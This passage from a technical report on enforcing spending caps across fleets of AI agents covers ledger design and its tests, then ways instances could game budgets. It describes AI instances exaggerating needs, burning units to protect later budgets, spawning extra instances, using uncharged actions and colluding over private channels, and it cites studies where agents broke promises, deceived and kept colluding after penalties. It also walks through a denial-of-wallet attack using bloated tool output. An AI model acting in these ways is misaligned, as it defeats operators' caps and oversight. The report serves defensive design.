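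A ledger outside the snapshot protects the cap even when an instance repeats an action. Suppose an instance with 11.5 units uses 6 and then returns to a checkpoint from before that action. Its context again shows 11.5 units, but the ledger shows 5.5, so the gate blocks it from reserving another 6. If the action had needed only 4 units, the gate would have allowed the repeat and deducted 4 units each time. The fleet would have wasted 4 units but stayed within its cap.

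To prevent the waste, the system has to recognise when a request repeats an earlier one. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions and, after a restore, having a second model compare each new request with the log. If a new request means the same thing as a logged one, the system returns the old result without acting again. They have not yet tested this, and they note that the second model could misjudge a request or be deceived.

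Restoring the ledger itself is much more dangerous. If the fleet spends 500 units after the last backup, restoring that backup makes those 500 units available again. Zhu and Wang suggest tying the ledger's records to something outside it that cannot be rolled back, such as a hardware counter or a replicated log. This can reveal the rollback, but the operator still has to recover the missing charges before allowing more spending.

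An instance presumed lost may also return after its replacement has started. The gateway has to fence it off, because a new generation number in the ledger has no effect on requests that the old instance sends straight to the gateway.

#### Combining work without adding budgets

If a reviewer combines the work of two instances that both refer to the same budget of 20 units, it may add the two figures and appear to have 40. Reading another instance's results does not transfer any budget, so the reviewer should start with no budget from either instance.

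If the instances have separate budgets of 4 and 3 units, the ledger can combine them into one budget of 7. It must first check that the budgets don't overlap, that both are current, and that no unfinished action is attached to the units being merged. It then closes both old budgets in the same transaction that creates the new one. Instances can also keep their budgets separate and choose which one to draw on for each action.

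### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang prove their general results by hand. They also ran a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a small model can reach. Their main model had two units and two actors, and included crashes, timeouts, transfers and late results. The checker found no violations in its 16,592 distinct states. It also found none in a separate model of splitting and merging, which had four units and only 21 states.

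They rewrote the main model in another language and again found 16,592 states, but this is weak confirmation because both versions follow the same specification. The main model also places each unit in exactly one state by construction, so checking it could not have revealed a unit in two states at once, and the handwritten proof has to rule that out.

The model checker caught two deliberately broken designs. The first refunded budget after a timeout, and the checker found a failure in four steps. The second merged budgets using old certificates without checking that they were current or separate, which turned four units into eight. Because the second design left out both checks, the result does not show what each one contributes.

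For the crash experiments, Zhu and Wang built a small ledger and gateway with separate databases. Across ten test cases, they forcibly stopped a process nine times, at moments such as just before or just after the system saved a reservation. Other cases included a lost reply and an action that finished after its budget's generation had ended. A separate checking program found no violations in the ten cases. When they also tested the timeout refund, the program detected it.

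The experiments ran on one computer with scripted events and no AI model. They did not cover merges or transfers between ledgers, which appear only in the proofs and small models. The test code is not public. Both researchers are affiliated with Accentrust, which develops governance technology for agents. No independent replication or published criticism appears to exist as of early October 2026.

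Ciliberto and colleagues provide the nearest independent support. They have published the code for their single-agent system, along with proofs that a computer can check. Their system also reserves money before each payment, but it does not test the rules for transfers or merges.

### What the proof needs

The guarantee depends on the system around the model in several ways:

- The operator issues the cap only once. Two separate grants of 1,150 units could each balance perfectly while the fleet spent 2,300.
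- The ledger saves each change completely or not at all, keeps it after a crash, and is safe from tampering.
- The gateway knows the most each action could use and prevents the action from exceeding it.
- The gateway recognises the same action in different forms, accepts it only once, and enforces fences.
- Receipts and proofs that nothing happened are genuine, complete and never contradict each other.
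- Every charged action passes through the gateway.

The last requirement is the most important and may be the hardest to meet. Even without its own password or payment key, an instance might trigger a purchase through a web browser or use a tool that calls another tool without going through the gateway. If instances spend 200 units in these ways, the six totals in the ledger will still add up to 1,150, but the fleet's real spending can reach 1,350.

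## How instances might exploit the division

The proof that a fleet stays within its cap does not depend on why its instances act. If every effect has a large enough charge, the gates enforce the budgets, and nobody creates budget, then no instance or group of instances working together can take the fleet past its cap, whatever strategy they follow.

A strategy can still change which instances get the budget and raise the fleet's total use to the cap. In the running example, the fleet needs 1,000 units on an average day. If its instances used all 1,150 units allowed by the cap every day, they would use 54,750 more units in a year. The operator should therefore choose a cap that would be acceptable if the fleet reached it every day, even if normal use is much lower.

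The fleet-wide cap fails only if an effect isn't charged to any budget, someone creates extra budget, or an assumption in one of the contracts is false. Better rules for dividing the budget can stop instances from taking each other's shares, but they can't fix these faults.

### Asking for more than an instance needs

Suppose two instances divide 100 units in proportion to the needs they report. The first needs 40 and the second needs 60, so honest reports give each what it needs. If the first reports 80 instead, it receives 100 × 80/140, or about 57 units, and leaves the second with about 43.

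The false report doesn't help the first instance here, because it would have received its 40 units anyway. But it does help when the budget is short. With only 80 units to divide, the first instance would get 32 if every instance reported honestly. By reporting 80, it would get about 46, which covers its whole need. An instance that doesn't know whether the budget will be short therefore has a reason to exaggerate every time.

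*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) simulates three agents that report their needs to a planner, and finds that agents have the most room to exaggerate when the resource is moderately scarce. When it is very scarce, the planner's rule limits even agents that report high needs, and when it is plentiful, honest agents already get everything they need.

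If the second instance expects the first to exaggerate and reports 120, the division of 100 units returns to 40 and 60, but the reports no longer show what either instance needs. The coordinator in Ye and Tan's negotiated rule limits how much it grants to any one instance. With a limit of 50, the first instance can get at most 10 units more than it needs, but the second cannot get the 60 it needs.

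Another option is to charge instances for their requests. Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, use a rule that divides a resource in proportion to bids and charges each agent for its share. Payment deters exaggeration only if an instance values what it pays with.

*Max-min fairness* removes the reward for exaggerating without any payment. The coordinator gives each instance the smaller of its report and a level L, which is chosen so that the allocations use up the budget. With a budget of 100, the two instances get 40 and 60 if both are honest. If the first reports 80, each gets 50, but the first needs only 40. Exaggerating doesn't help an instance that needs less than L, because it already receives its full need, or one that needs more, because it receives L however much more it asks for.

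The exaggeration still leaves the second instance with 10 fewer units. Under max-min fairness, an instance has no reason to exaggerate, but one that exaggerates out of caution takes budget from others.

Fleets often have several budgets, such as the six limits that Talluri and colleagues track, and an instance could misreport the mix of resources it needs. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends max-min fairness to multiple resources. A user's *dominant share* is the largest fraction it holds of any one resource, and the rule makes these shares as equal as possible.

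In an example by Ghodsi and colleagues, two users share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of the first user's tasks takes 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of the second user's takes 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. The first user can run three tasks and the second can run two, which gives each two thirds of the resource it uses most heavily. If the second user falsely claims to need 2 gigabytes per task, this division doesn't change. In a competitive market where both users start with half of everything, the same false claim would raise the second user's share of the processors from 55% to 60%.

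### Spending to protect the next budget

An instance can also influence its budget by using units it doesn't need. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80% of the time. Some users ran programs that did nothing useful just to reach the target.

Suppose two instances share 23 units a day in proportion to what each used the day before. Today, the first needs 7 units and the second uses 11.5. Tomorrow, the first will need 14. If it stops at 7 today, it will get 23 × 7/18.5, or about 8.7 units, tomorrow. If it uses another 4.5 units today on pointless work, it will get 11.5 tomorrow, which gives it 2.8 more units for useful work.

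Max-min fairness and dominant resource fairness do not prevent this, because they deal with false reports and this spending is real. One remedy is to base budgets on records that current spending cannot change. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which describes a defence against attacks that use up an agent's tokens, estimates each budget from complete, verified runs of ordinary tasks and then keeps it fixed. The estimates will become outdated when the work changes.

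*Carry-over*, which lets an instance keep what it saves, also removes the reason to waste budget. But carrying units from one day to the next can break a daily cap. If the cap is 1,150 units and the fleet uses 867 on Monday, carrying over the other 283 would let it use 1,433 on Tuesday. Under a daily cap, an instance should therefore carry over only priority, an earlier claim on the next day's 1,150 units. Units can safely carry over from day to day within a month if the cap is monthly.

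Audits can help against both exaggeration and waste, but the penalties may have to be very large. In the case with 80 units to divide, the false report gained the first instance 8 useful units. If the operator checks one request in ten, the penalty must exceed 80 units, the entire shared budget, to outweigh that gain. An audit also has to establish how much an instance needed, but the gate records only how much it used.

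Penalties may have little effect on AI instances. Ye and Tan note that most language-model agents exist for a single task, so there is no later period in which to punish them. Their system instead holds the orchestrator responsible for how it divided the budget. There is also little theory on how oversight, such as audits, interacts with the incentive to misreport, according to *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026).

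### Credits for unused budget

A coordinator that applies max-min fairness afresh each day ignores past allocations. Zahedi and Freeman (2026) give an example in *Credit Fairness* with three agents that each contribute one unit per round. Two of them want 2 units in each of three rounds. The third wants nothing in the first two rounds and 6 units in the last. Each agent wants 6 units in total, but the first two receive 4 each and the third receives only 1, because it gets no compensation for the units it lent.

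*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with credits. A user earns a credit when another user borrows one of its unused units, and spends a credit for each unit it borrows. When requests exceed supply, users with the most credits go first. An instance that wasted its spare units would therefore miss out on the credits it could have earned by lending them.

Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that a user can never increase the useful amount it receives over time by overstating its needs. The extra units use up credits, which lowers the user's priority later. Understating can help, because a user may give up units now to gain priority for a later round. Even with perfect knowledge of everyone's future needs, this raises a user's total by at most half, and a group of colluding users can at most double theirs. A user who predicts those needs wrongly can lose far more,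 and in a group of 100 could end up with 1/51 of what it would have received by reporting honestly.

These proofs cover only the version of Karma that guarantees no minimum share, and they assume that users never lie just to hurt others. A rule is *strategy-proof* if users can never gain by lying. Zahedi and Freeman classify Karma as not strategy-proof over many rounds because users can gain by understating. They also show that no rule that ignores users' identities can simultaneously be strategy-proof, avoid leaving useful units idle, and give lenders priority in recovering what they lent.

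In a fleet, credits should determine only which instance goes first. Credits then cannot push the fleet over its cap, because the gates still issue at most 1,150 units a day.

### When the users are copies

All these rules assume that instances compete, each wanting more budget for itself. If every instance pursues the operator's objective, none has a reason to lie, and the coordinator can send budget wherever the instances say it is worth most. A rule designed to resist lying could then make the fleet less productive.

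A strategy-proof rule stops an instance from gaining by lying about its own needs, but two instances that share an objective the operator doesn't have may still gain together. Suppose three instances share 100 units under max-min fairness and need 20, 50 and 50. Honest reports give them 20, 40 and 40. If the first claims to need 50, each gets 33.3. The first can then pass its spare 13.3 units to the second, which ends up with 46.7. The pair now has 66.7 units instead of 60, and the third instance has lost 6.7.

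Returning unused budget to the pool prevents one instance from passing it to another, but the first instance could still use its spare units to do the second's work itself. The operator can instead set a budget for each project, so that it doesn't matter how the instances within a project share it. This works only if the operator knows which instances are working together.

Copies may all lie in the same way, which can be harmless. If every instance doubles the need it reports, a proportional division stays the same. The division becomes skewed when differences in context lead some instances to exaggerate more than others, for example if one instance's instructions put more emphasis on finishing the task no matter what.

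### New instances with fresh budgets

A user of a shared computer system can't usually create more users, but an AI instance may be able to start more instances. Suppose the operator has issued all 1,150 units and an instance starts three workers. If each worker automatically receives 11.5 new units, the budgets now sum to 1,184.5. The contracts assumed that this sum would never exceed the cap. (Copying an instance's existing budget, discussed in the last section, breaks the same assumption.)

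The tree of budgets described earlier fixes this by taking each worker's budget out of its parent's. *Agent libOS* (2026), a paper on software for running and controlling agents, instead describes charging each action to the agent that takes it and to all of that agent's ancestors. A parent with 11.5 units could then allow each of three workers up to 11.5. If two of them use 4 units each, the parent has 3.5 left, so the third cannot use 4. The parent doesn't have to predict which worker will need the most, but all the workers must stay in contact with a shared record.

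Starting extra instances can also give a team a larger share without breaking the cap. Suppose the operator divides 1,150 units equally among however many instances exist. A team with one of the 100 instances gets 11.5 units. If it starts nine more, its ten instances get 10/109 of the cap, or about 105.5 units. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) draws on research into the same problem in auctions, voting and file sharing, where one person may appear under several names. The operator can prevent this by giving each team or task a fixed share, however many instances it runs.

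Karma gives each newcomer the average number of credits, so an instance with few credits could start a copy with a better place in the queue. The copy should receive part of its parent's credits instead. Karma also allows the total supply to grow when a user joins, which a fleet with a fixed cap must not allow.

### Effects that carry no charge

An instance with little budget left has a reason to prefer actions that carry no charge. If those actions have real effects, the fleet can exceed its cap even though every gate works correctly. This violates the assumption that the charges are sound. The flaws in impact measures and time windows described earlier can let such actions go uncharged.

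Users of ordinary computer systems have exploited gaps like this. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a cloud provider that set separate quotas for the map and reduce stages of data processing. Some users found the map quota too low, so they ran map work in slots meant for reduce work. This worked because the provider counted the slots but didn't restrict what ran in them.

A gate should therefore base charges on what an action can do, whatever the instance calls it. It should refuse any action it doesn't recognise, or charge the largest amount that action could use. The operator should also compare the ledger with independent records, such as invoices, when budgets are tight. While budgets are generous, a charge function can look accurate only because no instance has had a reason to choose uncharged actions.

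Some gaps remain even if the operator knows about them. Mohammadi identifies the main unsolved problem for a fleet-wide ledger as how much budget to deduct for effects that depend on what the rest of the fleet is doing.

### Charges that fall on someone else

Instances can also get other instances to spend budget on their tasks. If an instance with 11.5 units asks ten others to spend 5 units each on its task, it gets 61.5 units of work in total. The cap still holds, because each of the ten gates records the 5 units its instance spends, but the first instance has broken the assumption that nobody draws on another instance's share.

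The fix is to make each request draw on the requesting instance's budget. Before the receiving instance starts work, the ledger transfers it enough units from the requester to cover the most the work could use, and afterwards it returns any that are left over. An instance can then request only as much work as its own budget can cover.

The fleet can exceed its cap when its instances cause spending that is charged elsewhere. An instance might ask another department's agent to place an order, which the gate would then charge to that department or to nobody. If each of the 100 instances caused 3 units of spending this way, a fleet whose ledger showed the full 1,150 units would have caused 1,450 in total. The cap relies on the ledger covering every effect the fleet causes. To restore that coverage, the gate can treat a request to an outside agent as a charged action and reserve the most that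 the agent could spend in response.

### Exhausting another instance's budget

Someone outside the fleet can also deliberately run up an instance's charges. In a *denial-of-wallet* attack, the attacker makes a victim pay for unnecessary computing. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study attacks of this kind that work through the tools AI agents use, such as search services. The attacker controls a tool that the agent already trusts and makes it return far more text than necessary, which requires no access to the victim's passwords or computers.

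The cost multiplies because many agent systems send the whole conversation to the model again at every call. If the initial prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, the total input over N calls is

N × P + (N(N − 1)/2) × T.

With P = 1,000, T = 500 and 20 calls, the total is 115,000 tokens. If the tool returns 5,000 tokens each time instead, the total rises to 970,000. In 243 runs with six model families, Zhang and colleagues found that a session's total input could reach up to 14,293 times that of its first call. At list prices, the most expensive attack cost $3.40, while no harmless session cost more than $0.025.

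A budget caps the bill, but the attack can then keep the victim from finishing its task. Fixed budgets confine the damage to the victim, as they do with a faulty instance, but a shared pool needs a separate limit on how much each instance can take.

A low fixed limit also interrupts legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 workflows with one model and a spending limit of $0.10, and 13 succeeded. When they authorised further spending as the agent made progress, 22 succeeded. In a fleet, the extra budget would have to come from the pool. The evidence of progress should come from outside the instance, because an instance could otherwise exaggerate its progress, just as it could exaggerate its needs.

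Shortening old tool results also reduces the cost of each later call. Zhang and colleagues tested this on twelve tasks that depended on earlier results. Agents with shortened results completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with another, while agents whose old results were deleted completed only 2 with either provider. Few developers appear to have added protections against runaway costs. Only 71 of 3,830 public code repositories for a common way of connecting agents to tools showed any visible safeguard.

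### What experiments have observed

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI instances overstate their needs to get a larger budget. The closest evidence comes from matching, where participants rank the partners or places they want. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that language models misreported their preferences under a rule that rewards misreporting and were mostly truthful under two rules that don't. Under another rule that can reward misreporting, the models often ended up worse off when they tried to exploit it. These results suggest that the rule affects how truthfully models report, although ranking preferences is different from requesting a budget.

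Models also break promises when their instructions favour self-interest. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), four models publicly announced a choice and then decided whether to follow it. Each model broke between 54% and 68% of its announcements on average. But each was told to make a strategic decision that maximised its own outcome, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would break their word without that encouragement.

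An instance can make a misleading budget request without stating anything false. In *Trilemma* (2026), which studies agents acting on behalf of people, 41 agents made false claims, and another 66 misled others without saying anything specifically false. A direct instruction never to lie did not reduce either kind of deception. An audit that only checked budget requests for false statements could therefore miss many misleading requests.

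Some failures that look strategic involve no deception. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent chose between two servers and tried only to finish its own job. In one test, nine agents remained, and one server could take six jobs and the other two. When all nine learned that the larger server was working again, every agent running Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in all 24 groups, so three jobs failed while the other server stood idle. An agent that switched to the idle server would have been certain to finish its job.

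With two other models, giving each agent a different number, without instructions on how to use it, spread the requests across the servers. A similar measure might help when many instances request budget from a pool at once. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also reports surges in simultaneous requests, and suggests that similar models draw the same mistaken conclusions from a short history. Groups can also use up a shared resource without planning to. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites an earlier study, GovSim, in which most groups of language models failed to preserve a renewable resource.

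Evidence of collusion is more direct, but it comes from other kinds of tasks. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a cooperating group a private channel, without suggesting that they pursue a separate goal. Most of the nineteen models they tested showed some tendency to collude. But the term covers mild cases, such as a published example in which two agents agree not to duplicate each other's work. In other tests, agents used their messages to plan collusion but often didn't carry it out. Private channels may also exist where an operator expects none. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during an evaluation.

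Once collusion has begun, penalties may not end it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's code under a rule that they could accept work only after reading its complete log. The logs were too long to send, but accepting the work usually earned a reward, so the agents learned to ignore the rule. After Cahyono told them the rewards had stopped, pairs of three different models still accepted each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds.

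Fining agents for breaking the rule had no significant effect while the rewards stayed in place. An audit message that named the violation greatly reduced collusion in one model but had much less effect on the other two. Replacing one agent in a pair also failed while the rewards continued, because many of the new pairs soon began to collude too. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. Letting the agents send full logs, which made the rule possible to follow, ended it almost completely.

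A budget too small for the assigned work also gives instances a rule they cannot follow without failing, though Cahyono did not study budgets. Instances might then exaggerate their needs or help each other get around the division, but this is conjecture. An operator can look for early signs in the gate's records, for example by checking whether instances request more when budget is scarce even though similar tasks use no more than before.
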